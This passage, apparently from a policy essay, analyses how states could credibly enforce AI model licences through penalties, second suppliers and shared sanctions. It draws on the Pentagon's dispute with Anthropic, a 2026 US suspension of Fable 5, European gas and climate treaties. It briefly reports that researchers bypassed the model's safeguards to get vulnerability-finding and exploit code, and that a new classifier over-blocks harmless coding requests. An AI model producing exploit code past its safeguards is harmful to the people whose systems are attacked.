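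Michael also said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", since any developer can fall behind its rivals. According to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. But this official was using the department's unclassified platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their inboxes, so those limits may explain the difference, rather than the replacement models themselves.

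Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not brand the company a security risk or order contractors to cut unrelated ties with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The following week a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. The department had also relied on a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court sided with the department (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Contractors spent those months removing software that a court might have allowed them to keep, and a careful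 estimate of *m* would include that risk.

The Pentagon therefore needed about seven months to replace Claude, even with a huge budget and three willing domestic replacements, so the table's estimate of ten months for hospitals looks plausible. The Pentagon also avoided much of the loss by phasing Claude out, which let units keep using it until they had a working replacement. After a safety violation, the five states may not want to leave the violator's model in their hospitals for that long.

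### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June suspension gave customers no time to prepare. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received an order to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the order that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

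The government cited national security. Officials had reportedly found ways around the model's safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

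Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same and that the technique did not give access to any of Mythos 5's special abilities. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent statutory process.

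Customers lost the models without warning. Anthropic apologised and told them it believed the order was a misunderstanding. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of the people using AI. Organisations in allied countries waited longest. On 26 June the US government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Allies that had planned to check their own networks with Mythos 5 now knew that the US government could cut off their access in an afternoon.

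The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access began to return on 1 July. Lutnick said the models no longer needed an export licence. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

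Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of the company's commitments. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so customers continued to bear a small part of the loss after the models came back.

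The 18-day suspension probably did little harm for an order that applied worldwide. The models were three days old, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Most customers only had to make do with the next best model. If the order had come a year later and covered every Claude model, a suspension of the same length could have disrupted hospitals and banks. The five states likewise have reason to act soon after a model's release, before their own services depend on it.

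In both cases one government acted against a domestic company, so neither shows how a foreign home state or reluctant partners would behave. Anthropic also hadn't broken a common licence. The Pentagon disputed contract terms with it, and the Commerce Department acted on a suspected weakness in its safeguards. The two cases can help estimate how long replacement takes and how much users lose in the meantime, but not how much trade or cooperation is at risk.

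### Preparing a replacement before a violation

The Pentagon started looking for replacements after it had decided to drop Claude. The five states could start earlier by keeping a second supplier in use. They would choose another developer's model, put it through the security checks, train staff on it and continuously give it a small share of the real work. An unused standby contract would help much less, because models change every few months and the software around them changes too. Each hospital should occasionally run on the second model alone for a day to find out what breaks.

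Suppose this preparation let hospitals and tax offices switch in two months and software firms in one. If everything else in the table stays the same, the hospitals lose 0.7 instead of 2.3, the tax offices 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the firms 0.3 instead of 0.8. The total falls from 6 to 3.5, which is less than *v* = 4, so the threat becomes credible.

The margin is only 0.5. Each month of delay in the hospitals adds 0.2 to *m*, so *m* rises back above 4 if they take more than four and a half months to switch instead of two. Officials whose threat relies on a second supplier should therefore be sure of the switching time, and a trial run is the best way to measure it.

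The second supplier also has to remain available if the home state retaliates, so a developer from another country is safer. An open-weight model is also safer because the states can download it and run it on their own machines, although it may be less capable. Sankar named one, Nvidia's Nemotron, among the models the Pentagon now uses.

Portable software makes switching models faster, whichever replacement the states choose. A hospital's record system should be able to send requests to more than one model, and the hospital should hold its own data and instructions in a form it can take elsewhere. It also needs past cases for testing a new model, because instructions written for one model often work less well with another. These measures are fairly cheap if the hospital asks for them when it buys the system, but adding them later can mean rewriting the software.

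The states could also limit how much of their critical work any one developer does, for example by letting it serve at most half of all hospitals. Fewer hospitals would then have to move after a revocation. But some would have to use a model they think is worse, and the developer would have less to lose. If the limit reduced the developer's loss in a revocation from *s* = 12 to 6, the chance of revocation needed to deter it would rise from one in three to two in three. A limit that covers only critical uses avoids most of this weakening of deterrence, because the developer can still sell freely to everyone else.

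### Is the upkeep worth paying?

In the example, the developer complies if there is a second supplier. Otherwise it violates whenever it has the chance, and the enforcer loses 4 each time. If the chance comes up once every ten years on average, a second supplier prevents an expected loss of 0.4 a year, so the five states should be willing to pay 0.3 a year for one, but not 0.5. If the chance came up once every five years, they could pay up to 0.8 a year.

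Nearly all of this benefit comes from deterrence. If the developer violated anyway, the enforcer would lose 3.5 by revoking instead of 4 by doing nothing, a difference of 0.5, or only 0.05 a year. The states therefore gain little from a second supplier that the developer doesn't know about, so they should publish the results of their trial runs if the results are good.

Partial preparation can waste money. A second supplier that brought *m* down to 4.5 would cost money every year but would not change the decision of a developer that knew the figures. A developer that had to guess at *m* might still become more cautious.

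Treasuries pay for the upkeep in years without a crisis, when it is easy to cut. But paying early makes the threat of revocation more believable. When the states decide whether to revoke, money they have already spent does not count against going ahead, whereas the same money spent on an emergency replacement would.

A second supplier also keeps hospitals running when the main model fails and helps buyers negotiate when the developer raises its prices. If these benefits are worth 0.2 a year and upkeep costs 0.3, the deterrent effect needs to be worth only 0.1 a year to justify the expense.

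### How Europe replaced Russian gas

Europe made a far larger substitution after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By the European Commission's figures, Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021, or some 150 billion cubic metres. For Germany the share was about 55%. Russia also supplied about 45% of the EU's coal imports and just over a quarter of its oil imports.

EU governments agreed to ban Russian coal within about six weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. By early June they had agreed to ban most Russian oil, though that ban took effect several months later. They did not ban Russian gas. Coal and most oil came by ship and could be bought from other countries, but most of the gas came through pipelines from Russia, and Germany had no terminal of its own for receiving gas by sea. Russia's shares of EU coal and gas imports were almost the same, but gas would take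 longer to replace. A limit on one developer's market share can fail to account for replacement time, because a third of all hospitals may be harder to move to another developer than half of all software firms.

Germans argued about what an immediate embargo on Russian energy would cost. *What if?* (2022), by the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors, estimated that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's economic output by 0.5% to 3%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations irresponsible. The head of BASF, a chemicals company that used a great deal of Russian gas, warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War.

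Russia then cut the supply itself, reducing the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline from June and stopping it around the beginning of September. The European benchmark price, about €20 per megawatt-hour in ordinary years, briefly passed €300 in August. But Germany avoided a collapse, and the economists' range was closer to the outcome than the industry's warning. This was an imperfect test of their estimate, because the winter was mild and Germany had the summer to fill its gas stores, which would have been harder after an embargo in March.

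Germany opened its first floating gas import terminal in December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The EU took far longer to replace the rest of its Russian gas. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell to about 15% in 2023, rose to 19% in 2024 and was still about 13% in 2025. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining imports by the autumn of 2027, more than five years after the invasion. Hungary and Slovakia, which still depended heavily on Russian gas, voted against it.

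Taxpayers bore much of the cost. European governments set aside about €650 billion between September 2021 and January 2023 to shield households and firms from energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel. Germany nationalised Uniper, a gas importer whose loss of about €19 billion in 2022 came largely from having to replace missing Russian gas at market prices. Outside Europe, Pakistan and Bangladesh could not match European bids for shipped gas, and fuel shortages contributed to their power cuts.

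If five states switched to the same replacement model in the same week, they could also drive up its price or need more computing capacity than its developer had. A contract with a second supplier should therefore reserve enough capacity for a full switch.

Lithuania once bought all its gas from Russia, but it prepared to do without it by opening a floating import terminal in 2014, leasing the ship for about $69 million a year. As the opening approached, the Russian supplier Gazprom cut its price by about a fifth. In April 2022 Lithuania became the first EU country to stop importing Russian gas. Germany, with an economy many times larger, could not do the same that spring because it had never built a terminal.

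As a safeguard, a 2017 European regulation required governments to be able to meet peak gas demand if their largest single piece of gas infrastructure failed. The test covered pipelines and terminals but not who sold the gas, so a country could pass it with several pipelines that all carried Russian gas. A rule requiring hospitals to have two AI models ready would have the same flaw if one developer could supply both, or if both developers answered to the same home government.

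### Whether less dependence means less cooperation

For decades, German governments defended the gas trade partly by arguing that it gave Moscow a stake in good relations. The same argument applies to AI. A developer that earns a lot in the five states has a lot to lose there, and a home state that profits from those sales has a reason to keep passing on warnings. If the five buy less, both have less reason to cooperate. The home government may also conclude from the second contract that the five are preparing for a break.

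The gas trade did not prevent the invasion, and it made Germany more reluctant to punish Russia afterwards. But this is only one case, and Soviet gas had reached Western Europe fairly dependably through the last decades of the Cold War. Trade may well have helped keep relations steady for a long time before the invasion.

With AI, much depends on how much business the second supplier takes. If it does 15% of the work and the developer's loss from revocation shrinks in proportion, *s* falls from 12 to about 10. The developer then complies if it thinks the chance of revocation is above roughly 40%, compared with 33% before. This higher threshold is a small drawback if the second supplier is what makes revocation likely.

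The effect on cooperation could be more serious. With the second supplier's upkeep at 0.3 a year and the avoided loss at 0.4, the five states gain only 0.1 a year. If the home state responded by withholding warnings worth 0.15 a year, the five states would be worse off with the second supplier than without it.

The five can reduce that risk by requiring a second supplier for every critical use, whichever country the first one comes from. They can truthfully give Michael's reason, that the leading model keeps changing and no customer should rely on just one. They can also put the exchange of safety warnings into a separate agreement that does not depend on how much anyone buys. If a home government still takes offence, it probably never meant to go on cooperating after a revocation, and the five should assume a higher chance of losing its cooperation when they estimate *m*.

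## Choosing a penalty that is still worth imposing after a violation

Enforcing states lose less by revoking a licence if they have a second supplier. They can also write a milder penalty into the licence, which sometimes deters violations better than the threat of revocation.

In the running example, if the enforcer revokes the license, the developer loses 12 and the enforcer loses 6. If the enforcer lets the violation stand, it loses 4. Suppose the developer puts the chance of revocation at 0.2. It then expects to lose 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 by violating, which is less than the 4 it saves by skipping the tests, so it skips them.

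Now suppose the penalty is a partial suspension. The developer can keep serving its existing customers but can't sign new ones or sell new models. Under this penalty, the developer loses 5 and the enforcer loses 2. The enforcer would rather lose 2 than 4, so it imposes the suspension. A developer that foresees this complies, because 5 is more than 4.

The enforcer's loss could plausibly fall from 6 to 2 if existing customers keep their service, because this would avoid nearly all of the 4 that came from losing the model and the data-centre rent. The five would have to do without the developer's newest models, but the home state would have less reason to retaliate.

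Because suspension is the milder penalty, the developer complies only if it thinks the chance of being suspended is above 80%, whereas a one-in-three chance of revocation is enough. But the enforcer can justify a suspension more easily. With *v* = 4, a suspension is worth imposing if it undoes more than half of the harm. If the developer has since run the missing tests, deterring other developers has to be worth more than 2 to the enforcer to justify a suspension, and more than 6 to justify revocation.

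The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union responded by preparing tariffs on American goods chosen for their political sensitivity, including citrus fruit from Florida, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. The economist Scott Barrett describes this case in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) and warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

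### Why both sides may agree to forget a violation

A penalty that the enforcer is willing to start may still end too soon. Once a suspension has made the developer run the missing tests, each further month harms the five states and brings them little benefit. The developer also wants the suspension to end. If they agree to lift it after a fifth of its term, the developer loses about 1 instead of 5, and it may have gained more than 1 by releasing its model early.

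Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied this problem in games where two players meet again and again and can talk between rounds. A standard way to sustain cooperation in such games is to threaten that, if either player cheats, both will stop cooperating for good. Neither player can then gain by backing out of the punishment alone. But they can back out together:

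1. One player cheats, and the plan now tells both to stop cooperating.
2. Both would be better off if they went on as before.
3. One of them proposes to overlook the cheating, and the other accepts.
4. A player who expects this has nothing to fear from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin thought the usual theory was inconsistent here, because players who believe they can cooperate have no reason to stop believing it after a single lapse.

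They therefore proposed a stricter test. A plan sets out what each player will do after anything that might happen. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position when both would prefer another position that the same plan allows. The violator nearly always wants to drop the penalty, so the punisher must be the one to refuse. The punisher will refuse if it does at least as well under the penalty as it would by forgiving.

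The test is weak because it compares only positions within one plan. A stronger version also requires that there be no other credible plan that both players would prefer, and in some games no plan passes it.

### Letting the violator work off the penalty

A penalty can pass the weaker test if the violator keeps cooperating while the punisher does not. Van Damme worked out this solution, which economists call penance, in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

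Farrell and Maskin use the payoffs below. Here the players are a developer, whose payoff is listed first, and the enforcing states. The developer keeps the deal by following the safety rules, and the states keep it by buying on normal terms.

| | States keep the deal | States do not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the deal | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Developer does not | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both sides stopped cooperating after a violation, each would get 0 a round. They would soon resume cooperating, because that gives each of them 2 a round. Under penance, the developer keeps the deal for one round while the states do not, so the developer gets −1 and the states get 3. Both sides then cooperate again. The states insist on the penance because forgiving the developer would give them only 2 in that round.

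The developer also has a reason to accept it:

| What the developer does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Violates, then does penance | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Violates, refuses penance once, then does it | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A developer that violates gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round. Refusing the penance has the same effect. The developer therefore complies if it values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. A company close to bankruptcy, or one that thinks the next few months will decide who leads the industry, might not meet that condition.

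In a licence, penance could mean that the developer keeps serving its customers under supervision while it is punished. For a year it might provide its model free to hospitals and tax offices, pay a fine, and pay for inspectors who must approve each release. Suppose it loses 2 from the free service, 1.5 from the fine, and 1 from the inspectors and delays. The total, 4.5, is more than the 4 it saved. The five states receive 3.5 in service and money. If they lose 0.5 from the home state's displeasure, they are still 3 better off.

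Imposing the penalty leaves the enforcer better off than doing nothing, so the penalty no longer has to undo any harm to be worthwhile. Penance therefore suits the hypothetical case in which the developer has already run the missing tests and found no danger. A minister who wanted to end the penalty early would have to explain to the hospitals why they must start paying again.

A developer might refuse the penance, betting that the five will give in. The five need a fallback penalty, but the partial suspension would be enough without revocation, since the developer would lose 5 under the suspension and 4.5 under the penance. The five would lose up to 2 while the suspension lasted but gain 3 once the developer gave in, so they would have a reason to hold out. The United States made a similar exchange in 2018, when it replaced a ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE with a fine and outside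 supervision.

The licence has to set the terms beforehand, because after a violation the five might accept a fine of 1 to end the dispute, and the developer would gladly pay it. Any settlement that costs the developer less than 4 makes the violation profitable. No developer, however, would accept a penance that costs it more than the 12 it would lose by leaving all five markets.

Penance does not work in every relationship. Farrell and Maskin show that it must give the punisher at least its usual payoff and keep the violator below the violator's usual payoff, whatever the violator does in response. In their example of two firms that agree to keep prices high, this is possible only if each firm gets almost a third of the profit. A firm with a smaller share can earn too much by undercutting its punisher. Similarly, a developer that earns little in the five states has little reason to do penance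 there.

The five should also not accept penance when the model itself is dangerous, because they would be taking free service from a product they ought to switch off.

### Why ambitious agreements are harder to enforce

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) applies the same test to treaties among many countries. In its model, each country chooses whether to cut its pollution, and none can keep the others from sharing the benefit. A country that cuts pays *e* and gains *d* for each country that cuts, itself included. A country that does not cut pays nothing and gains *b* for each country that does.

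Suppose *N* countries have agreed to cut their pollution and one of them cheats. Under penance, only the cheat makes its cut for a round, and each of the others gets a payoff of *b*. If they forgave the cheat instead, all *N* countries would make the cut and each would get *dN* − *e*. The others therefore punish only if *b* is at least *dN* − *e*, so *N* can be at most (*b* + *e*)/*d*.

With *b* = *d* = 3 and *e* = 4, the limit is 7/3, so only two countries can sustain the agreement. Countries are less willing to interrupt cooperation when they gain more from it. With two countries, cooperation is worth 2 to each, and the punisher gets 3. With three, cooperation is worth 5 to each but punishing still yields 3, so the two injured countries forgive. With five, each injured country would give up 11 to get 3.

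Barrett also gives an example in which 150 countries can cooperate. In it, *b* = *d* = 1 and *e* = 149, so each country gives up 149 to receive 150, for a net gain of only 1. He concludes that a large group can enforce full cooperation only when its members have little to gain from it. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000), he adds that countries may do better with a broad but shallow treaty, which nearly all of them join because it requires little. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that climate negotiators have since confirmed this kind of prediction "with depressing regularity". But climate treaties may also be shallow because governments disagree about who should pay.

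Barrett's limit on the number of members does not apply directly to licensing. The countries in his model can punish a cheat only by polluting more, which hurts everyone. The five states would have the same problem if they responded to a skipped test by dropping their own safety rules, but they can instead deny sales to the one developer and keep the rest of the regime in place. Barrett notes that linking an environmental treaty to trade gives its members more ways to punish.

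His point about ambition does apply here. Violating a stricter rule saves a developer more, so deterring it takes a stiffer penalty, which usually costs the enforcers more. The partial suspension costs the enforcer 0.4 for every 1 it costs the developer. At that rate, an enforcer with *v* = 4 would impose a penalty that costs the developer up to 10. It could not enforce a rule that costs developers 12 to follow, unless breaking that rule did more harm and so raised *v*.

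Barrett thinks the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set emission limits first and gave little thought to enforcement, when they should have begun by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. For a licensing regime, this means estimating the penalty the five would really impose before deciding how much testing to require.

### Why the Montreal Protocol's trade threat was credible

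The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 4*, the text of the trade rules, required members to ban imports of the first listed chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to non-members starting in January 1993. Members could exempt a non-member if their meeting found that it was following the rules and had supplied the data to prove it.

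Barrett attributes the threat's credibility to leakage. When members make less of a chemical, production tends to move to countries outside the treaty, which undoes part of the environmental gain. A trade ban prevents this, so members had a reason to carry out the threat to protect the gains from their own cuts.

According to Barrett, the threat of restrictions was enough, and the members never had to impose them. When Russia, which was a member, looked likely to break the rules, the others signaled that they might restrict its trade, and he reports that this worked too. The treaty had also envisaged a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which the members never adopted because experts judged it impracticable.

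The Protocol had advantages besides the trade threat. Protecting the ozone layer brought large benefits at modest cost, so Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The companies that made the chemicals were also best placed to sell the replacements. Rich members paid developing countries' compliance costs, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. It is hard to say how much the trade threat would have achieved without these advantages.

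The Kyoto Protocol's penalties show what happens when the punishers gain nothing by acting. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one, or miss the target again. This resembles penance, but with no fallback if the violator refuses. Other members could also suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt buyers, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers, so some compliant countries would have had a reason to object in either case.

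Leakage also occurs under licensing, because a developer that skips tests can release its model sooner and take customers from developers that waited. If the five states tolerate this, more of their hospitals will use untested models, and other developers will have less reason to pay for tests. Barring sales of the untested model sends those customers back to companies that followed the rules. This part of a penalty benefits the enforcing states in much the same way as Montreal's trade ban, provided the other companies' models are good enough.

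### What each penalty costs and how it fails

The five states can choose among several penalties:

| Penalty | Cost to the enforcing states | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Legal expenses and the home state's displeasure | The developer does not pay, or pays and carries on |
| Deposit forfeited on violation | Very little once they hold the money | It is too small to deter, or too large for developers to afford |
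| Suspension of new models | Users wait for improvements | The dangerous model is already in use |
| Loss of membership benefits | Extra work and some lost cooperation | The developer can do without the benefits |
| Full revocation | All of *m*, which is 6 in the example | The states do not carry it out |

A fine brings in money, so the five states that impose it have little reason to drop it. But a developer with no assets in those states can refuse to pay, and they would need a further penalty to make it pay. A developer with loyal customers may also recover part of the fine by raising prices. Other governments may suspect the five states of looking for violations to raise money. The states could address this suspicion by letting an independent body set the amount, or by spending the money on safety testing that every member can use.

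A deposit avoids the problem of collection. The developer pays the money to a neutral holder when it receives its licence and loses it if it breaks the rules. After a violation, the developer would get the money back only if the five decided to return it, and they would gain nothing by doing so. But the developer has to do without the money in the meantime. If it could otherwise earn 4% a year more than the deposit pays, a deposit of 5 costs it 0.2 a year. The holder should be outside the home state, whose courts or government might otherwise block the transfer. Because a developer can lose a deposit only once, the licence should require it to pay in a new one before it sells anything else.

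Suspending new models spares the services people already depend on. It hurts a developer because models become outdated within months, and customers who want the latest one will look elsewhere. But the longer the suspension lasts, the more the five states' own firms fall behind competitors in other countries. The developer may also present a new model as an update to an old one, so the rules have to define what counts as new while still allowing security repairs. If the untested model is already in hospitals, suspending only later releases leaves the danger in place.

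Loss of membership benefits is an example of what Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, call outcasting, which means enforcing law without force by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. They find it throughout international law. Members of the International Coffee Organization, for instance, can expel a country that seriously breaches its obligations, and the country then loses its trade privileges. Exclusion can also be narrow. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, members turn away only the plant or animal that lacks the right papers. Hathaway and Shapiro see little risk of escalation in this, because nobody has to decide how large the penalty should be. Barring only the untested model would have the same advantage.

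The five states could offer licensed developers benefits that are easy to withdraw. They might accept one another's test results, so that a developer needs to pass only once, or give developers access to public computing centres and health data. A violator would lose these benefits but could keep serving its customers. It would have to pass separate tests in each state, and the states would need more testers.

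Outcasting works most reliably when the benefit depends only on the states that withdraw it. In a boycott, for example, they only have to stop buying. Hathaway and Shapiro contrast this with a port that orders an unsafe ship not to sail and may need force if the crew ignores the order. The five states can likewise stop their hospitals from buying a model, but the developer could still serve private users over the internet unless the states blocked it.

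Hathaway and Shapiro also point out that members find it hard to exclude someone who contributes a great deal. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling and received the right to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not used that right. The sum was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, but Antigua also bought 58% of its imports from the United States. A government whose hospitals get most of their software from one developer would be in a similar position.

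Full revocation is still necessary for a developer that will not change its conduct under any milder penalty, or whose models are too dangerous to leave in use. The enforcing states are more likely to fully revoke a license if they can try milder penalties first.

### Moving up in steps

A graduated penalty combines these measures, with revocation as the last step. The developer might forfeit its deposit at once and be suspended from selling new models. It could end the suspension early by accepting penance. If it refused for six months, or violated again, the five would revoke its licence.

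An enforcer that raises penalties in steps keeps some in reserve. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the Burma of 2011 as so isolated by sanctions that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. Similarly, a developer that has already lost everything in the five markets has no reason to comply with their regulators' demands.

Steps also give the enforcing states time to prepare. In the earlier breakdown of *m*, hospitals needed ten months to find a working replacement, and tax offices and software firms needed six. If all of them start looking on the day of the suspension, after six months the others are ready and the hospitals need four more months. The hospitals' loss from revocation falls from 2.3 to 1.1, the tax offices' from 0.7 to 0.1 and the software firms' from 0.8 to 0.2. The total falls from 6 to 3.6. Because this is less than *v* = 4, the threat of revocation is credible by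 the time it is due, although it was not on the first day.

This works only if almost all of the harm is still reversible after six months, because with *m* at 3.6 the enforcer revokes only if it can still undo more than 90% of it. If an untested model is helping people to attack computer networks, the five should withdraw that model at once and apply the steps to the rest of the developer's business. The six months also help only if hospitals use them to find a replacement, and those that expect the dispute to end in a settlement may not start looking.

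### When a penalty becomes a price

Critics of mild penalties argue that companies will treat them as a business expense. They are right whenever the penalty is smaller than the gain from the violation. A developer that saves 4 by skipping tests and pays a fine of 3 still gains 1 each time.

Raising the penalty for repeat offenders only partly solves this. If the penalty is 3 for the first violation and 8 for the second, the developer violates once, keeps a net gain of 1 and then complies. Every licensed developer could profit from one violation this way. Warnings and small fines suit honest mistakes, but for deliberate concealment even the first penalty should exceed what the developer saved.

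The enforcing states may not know how much a developer expects to gain from a violation. They might estimate the gain at 4 and consider a suspension that causes a loss of 5 sufficient. A developer racing a rival to market might expect to gain 10, so it would still benefit from the violation. Requiring the violator to hand over everything it earned from the untested model, as well as its deposit, helps because the penalty then grows with sales. The violator would still keep any lead it had gained over its rivals, which is a reason to suspend its new models as well.

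If a violation could cause a catastrophe, no fine is adequate, and the five need the model off the market however much the developer is willing to pay.

### When a penalty keeps developers out

Credible penalties can also discourage developers from applying for a licence, because even a careful developer may fear a mistaken finding. Suppose a licence is worth 0.5 to a small company after paying for tests, and the company sees a 5% chance of losing its deposit by mistake. With a deposit of 12, it expects to lose 0.6 and doesn't apply. With a deposit of 5, it expects to lose 0.25 and applies. Setting deposits in proportion to sales would make it worthwhile for small companies to apply without weakening the threat to large ones.

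A large developer has less reason to stay out of the licensing scheme, because it cannot sell in the five states without a licence. If it refuses to apply, it loses the same markets it would lose if its licence were revoked. The Montreal Protocol worked similarly, since its trade ban applied to countries that had never joined.

Large developers and their home states are more likely to join and press for weaker rules. Barrett warns that governments may weaken an agreement when they add penalties to it, so that they never face those penalties. The five may have to accept some weakening. Suppose they can choose between a rule that costs developers 4, backed by a suspension they would impose, and a rule that costs 12, backed by a revocation they would not impose. The weaker rule will lead to more testing.

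## Sharing the cost among the enforcing states

The figures so far are for five enforcing states acting as one government, so they leave out the sanctioners' dilemma, in which each state waits for the others to act.

In the next example, each of five states loses 4 if the violation stands. A state also loses 3 if it takes part in the cut-off. Each state that takes part adds 0.2 to the probability that the developer returns to compliance, so compliance is certain if all five do. A single government ruling all five would revoke the licence, because the violation would cause a total loss of 20 and the cut-off a total loss of 15.

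### What a state gains by staying out

A state that acts alone gives up 3 for a 0.2 chance of avoiding a loss of 4, which is worth 0.8. If all five states act, each gives up 3 and avoids the whole loss of 4. But the fifth state to join, like the first, adds only 0.2 to the chance, so it would give up 3 for a gain of 0.8. It does 2.2 better by letting the other four act without it.

The table compares each outcome with doing nothing:

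| States taking part | Chance of compliance | Gain to each participant | Gain to each state that stays out | Gain to all five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none stay out | 5 |

Each participant produces a benefit of 4 for the group at a cost of 3, but four fifths of that benefit goes to other states.

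If four states cut the developer off and the fifth keeps buying, the fifth gains 3.2 and the gain to each of the four falls from 1 to 0.2. The fifth state could also weaken the cut-off, because firms in the other four might reach the model through subsidiaries there and the developer might move staff and servers there. If this lowered the chance of compliance from 0.8 to 0.7, each of the four would give up 3 to get 2.8, so a single defection could end a cut-off that the other four would otherwise have continued.

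These sums also complicate the test of asking what a state would do if the other four were certain to revoke. A state that only feared going first would join them, but one that wanted the benefit without sharing the cost would stay out, even though it gains from joint action. A state that thinks the penalty too costly would also stay out. To tell these last two apart, officials should ask whether the state would vote for a binding rule under which either all five revoke or none does.

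A state with more at stake may act alone. With the same 0.2 effect on the developer's chance of giving in, it would do so if it stood to lose more than 15 from the violation. If it were also the developer's largest customer and could raise that chance by 0.5, it would act alone if it stood to lose more than 6. This is the rich and powerful enforcer that Thompson has in mind. But the other states would still give up 3 to gain less than 3, so they would leave enforcement to the large state, and the developer would hold out half the time.

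A government may also think about the next case. If its absence makes the others give up enforcement, the next developer will violate too and the government will lose another 4, more than the 2.2 it saved. This gives it a reason to take part only if it believes the others would give up without it.

### Who pays to punish in the laboratory

Volunteers in laboratory experiments often pay to punish a free rider for the good of a group, although this reasoning implies that nobody should. Economists study this behaviour with the public goods game, in which each player gets some money and can keep it or pay it into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the payments and shares the result equally among all the players. The group earns the most if everyone pays in, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

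In a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 students played in groups of four. Each student began a round with 20 units, and every unit paid into a group project returned 0.4 units to each member. The students played six rounds this way and six in which they could also fine one another after seeing who had paid what. Each unit spent on a fine took 3 from the target. The groups changed every round so that no two students met twice, so if a fine improved someone's behaviour, only the target's later groups could benefit.

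About 84% of the students fined somebody at least once. In the last round with fines, 78% of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without fines, 76% contributed 5 or fewer. But Sigmund notes in *Punish or perish?* (2007) that average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines, since a fine costs both sides money.

Governments that enforce a licence together will meet again, so their situation is closer to that of stable experimental groups than to that of groups whose members change. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) compared the two over ten rounds. With fines, stable groups contributed about 85% of the maximum and changing groups 58%. Without fines, the figures were 38% and 19%. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* (Gächter, 2014) also describes a version that lasted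 50 rounds. Players fined one another fairly often at the start but less than 10% of the time in the second half. Contributions stayed high because the threat of fines remained.

### Paying for a common punisher

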